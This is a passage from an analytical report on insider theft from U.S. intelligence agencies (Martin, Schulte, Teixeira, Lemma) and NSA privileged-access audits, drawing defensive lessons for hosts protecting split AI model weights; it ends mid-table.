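A Top Secret plan for operations against an enemy of the United States is stronger evidence that Martin got past the rules. A warning at the top restricted it to people with an "absolute need to know". According to the detention filing, Martin was not directly involved in the operation and had no need to know about it. The plan may be the undated anti-terrorism document in the indictment, which is described in similar words, but prosecutors did not connect the two.

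The filing does not explain how he got it. He may have had privileged access to the system that held it, a colleague may have left it on a printer, or someone may have put it on a shared drive. Each would point to a different failure, and only privileged access would make Martin comparable to Snowden.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Brief in Response to Order Dated February 16 2018* (2018) explains that people hold a classified document without authority if they have no clearance, have a clearance but no need to know, or have both but remove the document from the premises. Martin kept the documents at home, so he was guilty whether or not he had been entitled to read them at work, and prosecutors did not have to settle that question. A trial might have shown how he got access to each document, but he pleaded guilty three months before it was due to start.

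### Copies that outlasted the jobs

Martin's case is better evidence of a slower problem, in which a person keeps copies from one job after another, than of overlapping access. Nothing public shows that he held privileged access at two agencies at once.

Martin admitted stealing from his "workplaces" from the late 1990s onward. Investigators found that he moved from paper to compact discs and later to thumb drives as the technology changed, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. A document's date shows only the earliest he could have taken it, since he could have downloaded an email from 2002 many years later. But four of the Cyber Command documents date from the summer he was arrested or shortly before it, after he had reportedly left the NSA, so he was still adding to the collection in his next assignment. The last is dated August 17, 2016, ten days before the search.

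Withdrawing old permissions is the usual remedy for privilege creep. If an agency had closed Martin's accounts the day he left, it would have stopped him from taking more, but it would not have recovered the boxes already in his house.

An engineer could collect enough shares of split model weights to reach the threshold without ever having access to two hosts at once. In the earlier example with three hosts, she could copy the 9 while working at the first, the 5 at her next job with the second, and the 4 at the third a few years later. She could then recover the secret even if each host had carefully checked that she had no other current job. A 1996 status summary had probably lost most of its value to a spy by 2016, but an old share works as well as a new one unless the owner has refreshed the shares, which makes earlier copies useless.

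A share of a model's weights is about as large as the weights themselves, which favors the hosts because copying one is harder to hide than slipping a few pages into a bag. Much of what Martin took was also digital, but he collected it over two decades, and the public record does not show how much he took at a time.

Martin's use of paper also qualifies the case for disabling removable media, which looked like the strongest of the measures that might have stopped Snowden. Agents found a Top Secret email chain in Martin's car that he appeared to have printed from an official account. He had written notes on the back about the NSA's classified computer infrastructure, explaining even basic concepts, as though for an outsider. Blocking thumb drives would not have kept that printout in the building. It would do more to protect model weights, which are impractical to print.

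### Warning signs and an outside tip

The New York Times reported that Martin had drinking problems, a drunken-driving arrest, unpaid taxes and a charge of computer harassment, and that he had once posed as a police officer during a traffic dispute. Under the clearance rules, according to the paper, such events should have led the agencies to examine him further, but he kept his Top Secret clearance.

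Some of these signs are common among people who never steal anything, and they are easy to pick out afterward. His removal from the NSA is more significant. According to the officials who spoke to CNN, the agency asked Booz Allen to take him off its contract after conflicts with co-workers. The company moved him to the Pentagon contract, and he kept his clearance. Officials were then examining whether the removal should have kept him from getting another cleared position.

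Dell had found Snowden other work after the CIA turned him away, and Booz Allen did much the same for Martin. CNN could not learn what the conflicts were about, so the NSA's complaint may have had nothing to do with security. An agency that only wants a difficult contractor gone may not record a security concern, so a later check of the clearance database will find nothing.

On August 13, 2016, someone investigators believed to be Martin sent five cryptic Twitter messages to two researchers at Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow security firm. About thirty minutes later, according to SC Magazine, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began posting stolen NSA hacking tools online. Kaspersky told the NSA about the messages, which reportedly alerted the agency to Martin. *How a Russian firm helped catch an alleged NSA data thief* (Zetter, 2019), which bases its account of the tip on two people familiar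 with the investigation, concludes that the government's own monitoring had little to do with catching him.

Court records fit this account but do not fully confirm it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2018) describes messages, their recipient redacted, that asked for a meeting and contained the words "shelf life, three weeks". Monitoring did play a part once the FBI was interested, because records of Martin's government computer showed that he received notifications for the Twitter account. Judge Bennett ruled that the timing and Martin's access to similar material were sufficient grounds for a search. He also threw out what Martin told agents in his living room on the day of the search, because they had questioned him for four hours without reading him his rights. Martin had explained in detail how he took the material home, but the opinion does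 not include what he said.

A search warrant requires only a fair probability that agents will find evidence. Prosecutors never charged Martin with supplying the Shadow Brokers, and the group kept operating while he was in jail. Fortune (2017) reported that unnamed officials had told The Washington Post he took more than 75 percent of the hacking unit's tools, but the indictment does not mention such a theft. At the sentencing, prosecutors would say only that the timeline was among the facts of the case. The suspicion that he supplied the group was reasonable in August 2016, but it has since grown weaker and remains unproven on the public evidence.

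### Hoarding or stealing

Martin's lawyers described him as a compulsive hoarder. His public defender, James Wyda, told the court that Martin had an autism spectrum disorder that had gone undiagnosed for years, and that he drew his sense of worth from his work. The defense said he first took documents home to do his job better, then could not stop. His former wife had said in 2016 that he was always working on a laptop and was "a bit of a hoarder".

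The prosecutor Zachary Myers replied that this was simply stealing. He said Martin had collected only government documents and kept them in a logical order. Bennett also remarked that Martin seemed well organized for a hoarder. That is a fair objection, though a compulsive collector can still be orderly. Neither side claimed to have evidence that Martin meant to give the documents to anyone.

Even if the defense was right, the documents were in danger. Martin drove around with some of them and parked in an open driveway, and his home computers were so poorly protected that investigators considered whether a hacker had already been through them. A spy could have broken into one house in Glen Burnie to get secrets that four agencies were guarding separately. An engineer who collected shares out of habit would create the same risk of theft, even without intending to rebuild the model.

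### The companies that supply the staff

In 2016 more than 1.3 million people held Top Secret clearances, and about a third of them, over 445,000, were contractors, according to Marketplace's *Second theft of U.S. secrets likely won't hurt contractors* (2016). Most of these people did not work in intelligence, and the number who did is harder to establish, partly because the agencies kept poor counts.

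In 2014, the GAO examined the counts of core contractor staff at eight civilian intelligence agencies and offices, including the CIA but not the NSA. For 37 percent of the contract records it reviewed, the agencies had not kept documents to support the staff numbers they reported. They also calculated those numbers in different ways, and changes in the definition of a core contractor made it hard to compare years.

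In 2016, the journalist Tim Shorrock estimated in The Nation's *5 Corporations Now Dominate Our Privatized Intelligence Industry* that five companies employed about 45,000 of the 58,000 contractors in US intelligence, or nearly 80 percent. Booz Allen had the most, with 12,000, followed by CACI with 10,000, Leidos and CSRA with 8,000 each, and SAIC with 6,600.

These figures are rough estimates. Shorrock started with the number of cleared employees each company advertised and reduced it according to how much of the company's business was in intelligence. For the total, he used a leaked budget in which contractors made up about a fifth of 107,000 people in national intelligence programs. He assumed the same proportion among 183,000 people in military intelligence, where the Pentagon keeps the real figure secret. Several experts told him the military number was probably too low, which would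 make the five companies' share smaller. SAIC said his figure for the company was accurate, but Booz Allen called the figure for its own staff "false and not accurate".

It seems safe to conclude that a few firms supplied a large part of the workforce, but not that their share was 80 percent. The list is also out of date, since General Dynamics bought CSRA in 2018. Shorrock had earlier reported, in *The Corporate Takeover of U.S. Intelligence* (2007), that 70 percent of the intelligence budget went to contractors. That figure measures spending, including on satellites and software, rather than the number of workers.

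Concentrating contract work in five firms makes reassignment easier, because a manager can move a cleared worker from one agency's contract to another's without the worker changing employers. It also makes each firm's internal security more important, since several agencies depend on it at once. But it doesn't mean that the pool of workers is small. The five firms have 45,000 employees and could, in principle, give every agency its own staff and never move anyone.

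Booz Allen's security director told a conference in 2015 that after the Snowden leaks, the company had doubled its security spending and begun continuously evaluating 2,500 employees with the most sensitive access. The company also sold a service called Insider4Sight for spotting disloyal insiders (The Intercept, 2016). It is not known whether Martin was among the 2,500, so either the evaluation missed him or the company had drawn the list too narrowly.

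In October 2016 Booz Allen hired Robert Mueller, a former FBI director, to conduct an external review of its security. Fortune (2016) linked the decision to the company's second such case in three years. But US officials told CNN that the arrest had not made them more worried about Booz Allen or about contractors generally. On the morning news of the arrest broke, the Pentagon announced that the firm had won a $140 million contract to support the part of the Defense Intelligence Agency that protects the agency's computer systems.

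## The NSA's attempt to cut privileged access after 2013

Later in June 2013, General Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, told a congressional hearing that the agency had about 1,000 system administrators, most of them contractors, and was working on a two-person rule for them. In August he told a cybersecurity conference in New York that the NSA was cutting the number of its system administrators by about 90 percent and would automate much of their work.

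Both ideas were part of a larger program, Secure-the-Net, which the NSA began that June. It came to include 40 initiatives to tighten controls on computer systems and data and to increase oversight of staff. The director wanted all of them finished by June 2015. That month, the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

Congress then asked the DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal auditor, whether the NSA had fixed the weaknesses Snowden exploited. Its findings are unusually useful because they cover an agency's attempt to control privileged access across its whole workforce, rather than how one person got around the rules.

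### How the auditors checked

The DoD Office of Inspector General announced the audit in a January 2016 memo, *Audit of Controls Over Securing the National Security Agency Network and Infrastructure*. It finished the audit in July and issued the results on August 29 as *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives*.

They examined 7 of the 40 initiatives, choosing those they thought mattered most for network access, insider threats and oversight of privileged users. They visited NSA headquarters, NSA Texas, the Utah Data Center, and a laboratory at North Carolina State University where the NSA was a tenant. At these sites they interviewed managers and privileged users, read policies and logs, and tried to open server racks themselves.

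| Initiative | When the NSA reported it complete | Auditors' judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Write a new model for system administration | December 2014 | Effective |
| Count the administrators and remove access they did not need | August 2013 | Effective |
| Put data centers and machine rooms under two-person control | Still under way | Partial |
| Require two-stage authentication for administrators | Still under way | Partial |
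| Monitor privileged users with technology | Not public | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | July 2013 | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of people who may move data on removable media | March 2014 | Not effective |

The auditors did not choose sites or interviewees by statistical sampling, so readers cannot generalize from what they saw to every NSA site. They also picked initiatives they considered risky, so the other 33 may have gone better. These choices affect the findings about the number of privileged users less, because those findings concern agency-wide records.

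Even the auditors' favorable judgments rest on fairly light tests. The new model sorts administrators into tiers and is meant to give each only the access their tasks require. The auditors confirmed that the tiers were documented and watched how the NSA requested and approved privileged access. The policy defining the tiers is dated January 20, 2016, more than a year after the NSA reported the model complete and two weeks after the auditors announced their work, though an earlier version may have existed.

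Two-stage authentication requires administrators to prove their identity in at least two separate ways, so a password borrowed from a colleague would be much less useful. The NSA had started with some of its highest-risk administrators but did not yet require it for all system and network administrators. Officials told the auditors that they had no formal process for deciding whom to include first.

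### A count nobody could reproduce

Before the reforms, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access to its systems. Shortly after the disclosures, it gave ODNI a figure, which officials told the auditors came from a manually kept spreadsheet they no longer had. The auditors repeatedly asked for records of the number of privileged users before and after the cut, or of how many people had lost access, but the NSA could not produce them.

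The agency's deputy chief information officer said the NSA had instead "arbitrarily" removed privileged access from some users and told them to apply by email if they wanted it back. Between July and September 2013, officials considered each person's justification before restoring access. Several users confirmed this to the auditors. The other privileged users kept their access without reapplying.

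Making people reapply is a sensible remedy for privilege creep. In an ordinary review, a manager has to notice an old permission and decide to remove it. Here the permission lapsed unless somebody justified keeping it, and people who had moved to other work had little reason to do so. But the remedy couldn't address the access of people who weren't required to reapply, and the NSA had no method for choosing whom to include.

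The timing is also hard to defend. The NSA recorded the reduction as complete in July 2013, when people were only starting to reapply. According to its own records, it did not finish counting its administrators until August.

The auditors used emails to compile a timeline of the number of privileged users on various dates from March 2014 to May 2016. It shows that the number rose steadily once people began to enroll again. The auditors concluded that the exercise had given the NSA a baseline from which it should have started making reductions, but the agency had reported this baseline as the reduction.

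Much the same thing happened with data transfer agents, the staff authorized to copy information to or from a system on removable media. Some do this as their main job, while others are administrators who need to transfer data for maintenance. The NSA had kept its list of these agents by hand too, and the file became corrupted in the months before Snowden's disclosures. Officials later estimated how many agents there had been but acknowledged that they could not support the estimate.

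This time the NSA made everyone who wanted the authority reapply. It collected requests between January and March 2014, found fewer than it had estimated, and declared the initiative complete. To use invented numbers, if officials guess that they have 1,000 agents and then receive 800 requests, they know how many people asked for the authority, but they haven't shown that they removed 200, because the 1,000 was a guess.

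The deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the exercise was meant to identify and vet all the agents, and was never designed to reduce their number. That is a reasonable goal, and probably better than a numerical target, but it was not the initiative's stated aim. The number of approved agents then rose through September 2014 and March 2015.

These increases are limited evidence of privilege creep, because a total can rise even if nobody keeps access they no longer need. Some of the early growth among privileged users must have come from people regaining access they had just lost, and new systems need new administrators. The figures for data transfer agents are cumulative totals, and the auditors warned that they could count a person with both kinds of transfer authority twice. Nobody reports checking whether each person's added access matched their current duties.

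The missing records are more telling, because an agency that cannot list its privileged users cannot systematically withdraw old permissions, whether or not the total is growing. The problem is worse for overlapping access. Finding an administrator who works on two organizations' systems requires comparing two lists, and in the summer of 2013 the NSA did not have a reliable list of its own privileged users.

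### Unlocked racks behind controlled doors

Two-person control in this program required two authorized people to be present for access to data centers and machine rooms. Someone with physical access to a server may be able to remove a disk or attach a device, so controlling entry to these rooms can cover actions that account restrictions would miss.

The DoD Office of Inspector General found that staff at the sites it visited followed consistent procedures for deciding who could enter the server rooms, but that controls inside were looser. At NSA Texas, the Utah Data Center and the North Carolina laboratory, it found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment. The NSA also had no guidance on managing keys and did not sufficiently oversee people and equipment in the rooms. The released text does not name headquarters among the sites with unlocked racks, but the government redacted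 much of the surrounding passage, so the omission may not mean much.

Two-person control still applies when racks are unlocked, since a second person should be in the room, but it depends more heavily on that person. Locks limit a technician replacing a server part to the rack that holds the server. Without them, the technician can reach every server in the row, and the second person has to notice if the technician opens the wrong rack, perhaps without knowing which rack the job concerns.

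The North Carolina laboratory most resembles a commercial hosting arrangement of the four sites, because the NSA did not control it. But the Utah Data Center belonged to the NSA and had the same fault, so outside control of the site would not explain the fault.

### Urgency, changing missions and shared systems

The auditors blamed the poor results mainly on the lack of a plan. The NSA had chosen its initiatives through working groups that did not document their discussions, and it had not decided in advance what would count as completing each one. Officials sometimes wrote the internal report on an initiative after declaring it finished. The agency did not assess the risks to its own systems until April 2016, almost three years after the effort began.

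Gregory Smithberger, the NSA's chief information officer, asked the auditors to reword a sentence in which his deputy said the NSA was "more concerned with taking an action than assessing specific risks". He preferred to describe the approach as tactical, or as a response to an urgent threat. He also said that finishing everything by June 2015 had not been feasible, and that he considered the agency's progress in a short time "a good news story".

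He also argued that the NSA was trying to secure computer services that had to keep changing, because its missions changed daily with world events. Meanwhile, the intelligence agencies were moving from "need to know" to "need to share" and building a common computing environment. Smithberger wrote that these policies had completely changed how information technology had to support its customers, and that the NSA was doing "the lion's share" of the technical work to adapt.

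Smithberger's argument has some merit. A project that connects several agencies' systems needs people with privileged access to build and maintain it, so the number of privileged users could grow even if managers approved every request carefully. A 90 percent cut would then be unrealistic unless automation replaced much of their work. But the argument does not explain the missing spreadsheet, or why the NSA reported a reduction it could not document. If missions change every day, the NSA has more need for an up-to-date list of who has access to what.

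The auditors accepted that the NSA had reacted quickly to a changing situation and that its reforms had reduced some of the risk from insiders. They also agreed with Smithberger that no agency can eliminate that risk. But they declined to change the report, because they thought the NSA could have acted quickly and still had a strategy. They concluded that the program had not fully reduced insiders' ability to take data. They issued the report two days after the FBI searched the home of Harold Martin, whose thefts had continued throughout the reforms.

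Smithberger agreed with every recommendation, but the auditors considered several of his answers incomplete. His plan for two-stage authentication left out some system and network administrators. He did not commit to automated monitoring of everyone with privileged access or explain how the NSA would ensure that managers approving this access used consistent standards. The auditors gave him until September 27, 2016, to say more.

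### What the redactions hide

The audit stayed classified until June 2017, when the government released a censored copy after a Freedom of Information Act request (Government Executive, 2017). The NSA responded that it had "never stopped seeking and implementing ways to strengthen" its security, according to ExecutiveGov's *DoD Inspector General* (2017). The same article lists two-person control among the measures the NSA had carried out, but the auditors judged it only partly implemented.

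The censors removed every count of privileged users and data transfer agents. They also removed the NSA's starting figure, its target, and the values on the auditors' timeline. Readers can therefore tell that the number of privileged users rose, but not by how much.

Alexander's 90 percent figure cannot be checked against the audit either. He was speaking about system administrators, while the initiative that failed covered all privileged users. The auditors credited the NSA with removing access from some administrators who did not need it, but the number of administrators who remained is secret.

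Most of the detail on monitoring is missing too, so the public cannot tell which administrator actions the NSA's software could detect in 2016. The formal recommendations are largely blacked out, but a summary elsewhere in the audit is readable. The auditors wanted milestones for extending two-stage authentication and automated monitoring to all system and network administrators, consistent rules for granting access, and a periodic check of how many privileged users and data transfer agents the NSA needed.

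The unredacted text does not separate contractors from government employees or report how many of the NSA's privileged users also had such access at another agency. This may be the most important gap for the question of overlapping access, and redaction may not explain it. The auditors were asking whether the NSA controlled access to its own systems, and their method would not necessarily have found an administrator who was authorized to use both those systems and others elsewhere.

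### Later audits

The Army's Intelligence and Security Command also had trouble withdrawing privileged access. In January 2018 the Pentagon's auditors told it to recheck everyone with privileged access to JWICS, the network that several agencies share. They also told it to promptly revoke any access that did not match a person's current work, and the command agreed to do both.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Followup to DODIG-2018-068* (2019) found that the command's steps to correct its records and revalidate its users had not improved its controls. The command then promised quarterly reviews, better training for its record keepers, and an online tool to store the paperwork for JWICS accounts, including those of people outside the command. Including outside users could help reveal overlapping access, at least on JWICS. The auditors kept their recommendations open until they could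 verify that the reviews were happening and the tool worked.

The NSA's own inspector general began publishing unclassified versions of its twice-yearly reports to Congress in July 2018. The first covered the six months through March 2018 (NSA Office of the Inspector General, 2018). These reports summarize many investigations in a few lines each, so they are much weaker evidence than the 2016 audit, but they come from inside the agency and appear regularly.

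Data centers and equipment rooms still did not have proper two-person controls, according to Defense One's (2019) account of the report for October 2018 to March 2019. The NSA also failed to scan removable media properly for viruses, and its system security plans were often wrong or incomplete. These plans record which protections a system needs and which it has, so an inspector who relies on an inaccurate one may not know what to look for.

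*NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (Burgess, 2022) describes a later report in which the same three shortcomings appear in almost the same words. Burgess, a former CIA officer, added that the NSA had not yet acted on earlier recommendations about policing removable media. The agency was due to start a review by December 30, 2021, more than eight years after Snowden carried files out of a building in Hawaii.

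The wording is identical three years apart, perhaps because inspectors found the fault again at new sites, or perhaps because the inspector general carried forward an old finding that the NSA had never resolved. Neither article gives the number of rooms or sites involved, so the problem could have shrunk a good deal in those three years, though it had not gone away.

In the second half of fiscal year 2021, the NSA Office of the Inspector General also reviewed trends from 57 inspections of NSA field sites over six years, according to its *NSA OIG Releases Unclassified Semiannual Report to Congress*. During another inspection, the office found a joint task force of several agencies accessing data without proper authorization, and issued an urgent report. It is unclear from the public summary whether administrators were involved, but the case shows that unauthorized access can arise from an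 official arrangement between agencies, without a rogue employee.

Some of the results were better. The NSA Office of the Inspector General rates eight areas of information security each year on a five-level scale, where 1 means improvised and 5 means optimized. Identity and access management, the area closest to privileged access, scored 3 in both fiscal 2018 and fiscal 2019, which means that the agency applied its policies consistently. It was the NSA's strongest area both years.

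The same report found that the NSA had no comprehensive policy for retiring computer systems and did not consistently keep records of the ones it had retired. The inspector general warned that a system marked for removal could keep running on the agency's networks for a long time without the agency knowing. Any administrator accounts on such a system could also remain, even if managers carefully reviewed access to the systems they knew about.

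Outside auditors tested the NSA's information security again between October 2024 and May 2025. They made 13 findings and judged the program as a whole not effective, according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). Under White House budget office guidance, an effective program scores at least 4 out of 5. Access management was the agency's best area in 2019, but it scored below that level. The auditors attributed the findings to managers' failure to consistently carry out and enforce existing security policies.

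That judgment covers everything from governance to recovering after an attack, and the published summary does not link any of the 13 findings to privileged users. The list of unfinished recommendations gives only dates and reference numbers, the oldest from March 2011. The same report covers a joint inspection of NSA Hawaii, where Snowden had worked, but the public version describes only the purpose of the visit.

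## Joshua Schulte and Jack Teixeira: technical insiders who were not contractors

Joshua Schulte and Jack Teixeira both did technical work on classified networks as government staff. Schulte wrote software for the CIA, and Teixeira maintained networks for the Massachusetts Air National Guard. Their cases help test whether the outsourcing of intelligence work explains the thefts by Snowden and Martin, who both worked for contractors.

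### How Schulte got his rights back

From 2012 to 2016 Schulte worked at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which breaks into the computers of foreign governments and terrorist organizations. He was a developer, but for a time he also helped administer a server and a set of programs that his colleagues used to build hacking tools. *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, summarizes the evidence from his trials.

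In March 2016, after Schulte had disputes with another developer, managers moved him to a different branch, and he lost his rights over a project he had worked on. In April he used his administrator privileges to restore them. The CIA noticed and warned him, and the center's leaders ordered that administrator privileges be moved immediately from the developers to another division.

This was a faster response than any the NSA made to Snowden, but it came too late. Schulte had secretly opened an administrator session on one of the servers before he lost his privileges, and the session was still running. Many systems check a user's rights mainly at login. Removing someone from the list of administrators prevents the next login, but an open session can keep its original rights until somebody closes it.

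On April 20, after the other developers had left the office, Schulte used the session to restore his privileges. He broke into the backups, copied the archives of the center's hacking tools, returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the archives to WikiLeaks from his home computer. He stayed at the CIA until November 2016, and WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017 under the name Vault 7.

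Prosecutors needed two trials to prove this. In March 2020 a jury convicted Schulte of contempt of court and lying to the FBI, but could not agree on the more serious counts. A second jury convicted him in July 2022 of stealing and transmitting national defense information, and of sending harmful commands to the CIA's computers. Judge Jesse Furman later threw out a conviction for obstruction of justice but upheld the espionage and hacking convictions. Prosecutors said that Schulte wanted revenge on the CIA, which is plausible, but the jury did not have to decide his motive.

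In February 2024 Furman sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison, about 33 for the espionage counts and the rest for child sexual abuse images the FBI found on his computer. *A record sentence in the 'Vault 7' leak case*, a newsletter article from the press-freedom group RCFP, calls this the longest sentence so far for disclosing defense information outside traditional spying. It is a record only if all 40 years are counted, because a court-martial gave Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst, 35 years in 2013. Furman said at the sentencing that the full extent of the damage would probably never be known, but that he had "no doubt it was massive" (Fortune, 2024).

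### What the CIA found on its own network

The CIA's internal investigators finished their report in October 2017, eight months before prosecutors charged Schulte with the leak. Part of the report became public because lawyers introduced it as evidence at Schulte's first trial. Senator Ron Wyden then obtained a redacted excerpt from the Justice Department, according to his *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

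The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimated that an employee stole between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in the spring of 2016. The task force called its views on the scope and timing of the loss "educated assumptions" because the development network, DevLAN, did not record what its users did.

It also converted the estimate to between 11.6 million and 2.2 billion pages, or about 64,000 pages per gigabyte. Prosecutors in Martin's case had used 10,000 pages per gigabyte, so the page counts in the two cases are not comparable, and gigabytes are a better measure of both.

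The investigators were more confident about what WikiLeaks had received. They believed it had everything from two parts of DevLAN, a store of source code and a site where developers shared documents. They thought it probably did not have the "Gold folder", which held the finished tools, because WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools even though the folder contained newer and more easily exploited ones. The folder was also better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to copy. Prosecutors later described the stolen files as the entire tool-development archives but did not say whether these included the Gold folder.

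The task force called day-to-day security at the center "woefully lax". Users shared administrator-level passwords, and most of the sensitive hacking tools were not compartmentalized. The center had no effective controls on removable media, and old data stayed available to users indefinitely.

Shared passwords make privileged access hard to withdraw. Someone whose account has been deleted can still use a shared password they remember, so the agency has to change it for everybody. Shared passwords also make investigations harder, because a log can show which account someone used but not which of several people it was. Prosecutors attributed the theft to the session Schulte had left open, not to a shared password, but the CIA would have had to end that session and change the shared passwords to be sure it had shut him out.

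Because of the lack of monitoring, the CIA did not know about the theft until WikiLeaks announced it almost a year later. The investigators noted that if the thief had given the files to a foreign government instead of publishing them, the agency might still not have known. This suggests that the known cases include few of the insiders who never published what they took.

DevLAN had nonetheless complied with all the CIA's requirements. The agency monitored its main office network but largely let the units that ran separate "mission systems" decide how to police themselves. Its security reviews and training for privileged users concentrated on people with elevated rights on the main network, and left out privileged users on mission systems and developers with unusual access. As a result, the reviews did not cover the network that held the CIA's hacking tools. The NSA, by contrast, had failed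 to keep a reliable list of its privileged users.

The task force also concluded that the CIA had failed to act in a coordinated way on warning signs about someone with access to its secrets. The medical, personnel, security and counterintelligence offices and line managers did not always combine what they knew, even though they all worked within one agency, without a contractor between them. The public text does not name Schulte or list the signs.

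### Why a support technician could read Top Secret intelligence

Teixeira enlisted in September 2019 and worked as a computer specialist in an intelligence squadron at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod. Officials approved him for Top Secret and compartmented information in June 2021, and he started full-time federal duty that October. By about February 2022 he was posting classified information on Discord, an online chat service. At first he typed out what he had read. Around January 2023 he began posting photographs of documents he had taken home because he was afraid of being caught copying them at work.

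Teixeira had access to many classified systems, including JWICS, because he had to maintain them. His JWICS access also gave him access to the intelligence on it, although the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) found that technicians like him needed access only to the systems, not to the intelligence on them.

Nothing in the public summary suggests that Teixeira used administrator rights to get around a restriction. He seems mostly to have opened intelligence websites that his access allowed him to see, which an analyst on the same network could also have done. His technical job explains why he had access to JWICS, but it may not have given him any special power on the network.

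The unit also failed to clearly separate maintaining a network from reading what was on it. Under a program called "know your why", leaders encouraged technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings to understand why their work mattered. The Air Force Inspector General considered this improper because the briefings contained more sensitive information than the technicians needed and made it awkward to question anyone's need to know. Some members of the unit believed that a person with the right clearance and a JWICS account could read anything they found there.

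Part of the confusion came from the rules, most of which require the person handing over information to decide whether the recipient has a need to know. On a network like JWICS, a reader can open a page directly, so there may be nobody to make that decision.

On nights without an intelligence mission, Teixeira and two others were the only people in the secure facility. Their main duties were to check the heating and air conditioning and answer the phones, and they sometimes worked alone for hours. Nobody controlled what they printed, so anyone on the shift could have printed large numbers of documents from JWICS unnoticed.

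### Four warnings that stayed in the squadron

Members of the unit caught Teixeira taking an interest in intelligence outside his duties four times in about six months.

| Date | What they noticed | What the unit did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was viewing intelligence on Top Secret websites | Someone told his supervisor, but nobody wrote it down |
| September 15, 2022 | He was viewing intelligence again and writing on a sticky note | They told him to shred the note and stop, and wrote a memo |
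| October 25, 2022 | At a briefing, he asked very detailed questions and tried to answer others with apparently classified information | They ordered him to stop his "deep dives", and wrote a second memo |
| January 30, 2023 | He was viewing intelligence again | They wrote a third memo, told squadron leaders and gave security officials a much milder account |

In September nobody checked what was on Teixeira's note, or whether he had shredded it. In October he said the information was also publicly available, but the investigators did not believe him. The security officials who heard about him in January did not receive the memos or an accurate description of the problem, and they did not investigate.

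The Air Force Inspector General found that Teixeira's supervisor learned of the incidents, and that three people in his supervisory chain knew they had to report what they had seen and deliberately did not. Some members of the unit were afraid security officials might "overreact". The investigators thought a full report from any of the three could have shortened the leak by several months. That estimate seems about right, since almost seven months passed between the incident with the note and Teixeira's arrest on April 13, 2023, and he started posting photographs well into that period. A report in September would have come too late to prevent his first posts.

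Teixeira's unit lacked some information about him through no fault of its own. His background check had turned up some negative information, though not enough to deny him a clearance, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure*. The officials who approved him told his unit only that he had been approved. If the unit had known the details, it might have reacted faster to what it saw later.

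Responsibility for discipline was also divided. Because Teixeira was on federal duty, his unit had to coordinate any formal punishment with another squadron at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland. Some witnesses said this took so long that supervisors preferred a talking-to or an informal memo. Airmen could receive several such memos without the right commanders or security officials hearing about them.

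MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord* (2023) reports that the Air Force disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and relieved the wing commander, Colonel Sean Riley. The Washington Times (2023) wrote that Riley and others had failed to act after learning that Teixeira was posting classified information. But the same article quotes an Air Force statement that investigators found no evidence that his supervisors knew about the posts. They knew he was reading things he shouldn't and should have reported him, but failing to do so is less serious than ignoring a known leak.

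The inspector general wrote before any trial and so described the leak as alleged. Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024 to six counts of willfully retaining and transmitting national defense information, and in November a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

### What difference a contractor makes

Schulte and Teixeira were not contractors, but like Snowden, who was, they got their access from technical jobs. There is too little public information to tell whether Martin, another contractor, did too. A contractor's account can have the same rights as an employee's.

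Schulte's and Teixeira's organizations did not obviously respond to warnings better than those in the contractor cases. The CIA took away Schulte's privileges but missed his open session, and Teixeira's supervisors repeatedly told him to stop but left him able to continue. In the contractor cases, the CIA's doubts about Snowden did not reach the NSA, and Booz Allen moved Martin to another contract after the NSA asked for his removal. All four men kept or regained access to classified systems after someone in authority had reason to worry about them.

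Replacing contractors with employees would therefore not have removed the problem. But technical access alone does not explain the losses. The CIA could have closed Schulte's session, and three people at Otis could have made a full report.

There is still a good argument that contractors make matters worse. A contractor's employer may know about complaints, absences and failed placements, while the agency knows what the person did on its network and what investigators found in the background check. The employer also has a commercial reason to keep quiet, and no official is in charge of both organizations. The CIA's offices failed to combine what they knew. Its director could order them to do so but could not give Dell the same order.

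Using a contractor plausibly adds another gap between the records kept on a person, and Snowden's move from the CIA to the NSA fits this. The Schulte and Teixeira cases are not evidence against it, because they show only that records can be divided without a contractor. Four cases cannot show how much the extra gap matters, especially since all four are known because something went badly wrong. They leave out any case in which an agency or company received a warning and quietly removed the person.

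The argument also applies to AI hosts that employ all their engineers directly. If an engineer works for one host and then another, each company has its own personnel file and access logs, and neither has authority over the other.

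## Abraham Lemma: one IT contractor at three agencies

Abraham Lemma worked days as a contract analyst at the Justice Department and evenings at a State Department computer help desk, with access to classified information at both. On November 3, 2026, he pleaded guilty to conspiring to give national defense information to the Ethiopian government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026) lists a third agency where he worked, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO).

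Lemma agreed to a prison term of 120 to 262 months (ten to almost twenty-two years). Judge John Bates has not yet sentenced him. According to allAfrica's *Ethiopian-American Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026), the hearing is on April 14, 2027, and the court still has to accept the plea agreement.

Lemma pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that ran from 2021 until his arrest in August 2023. Most of the public detail about his jobs and methods comes from a document written before his plea, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Criminal Complaint* (2023), in which an FBI agent set out the grounds for arresting him. The agent had to show only probable cause, and no jury tested the details. But many of them rest on the State Department's computer records, which are better evidence than colleagues' recollections.

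### Days at Justice, evenings at State

| Agency | Dates | Company | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
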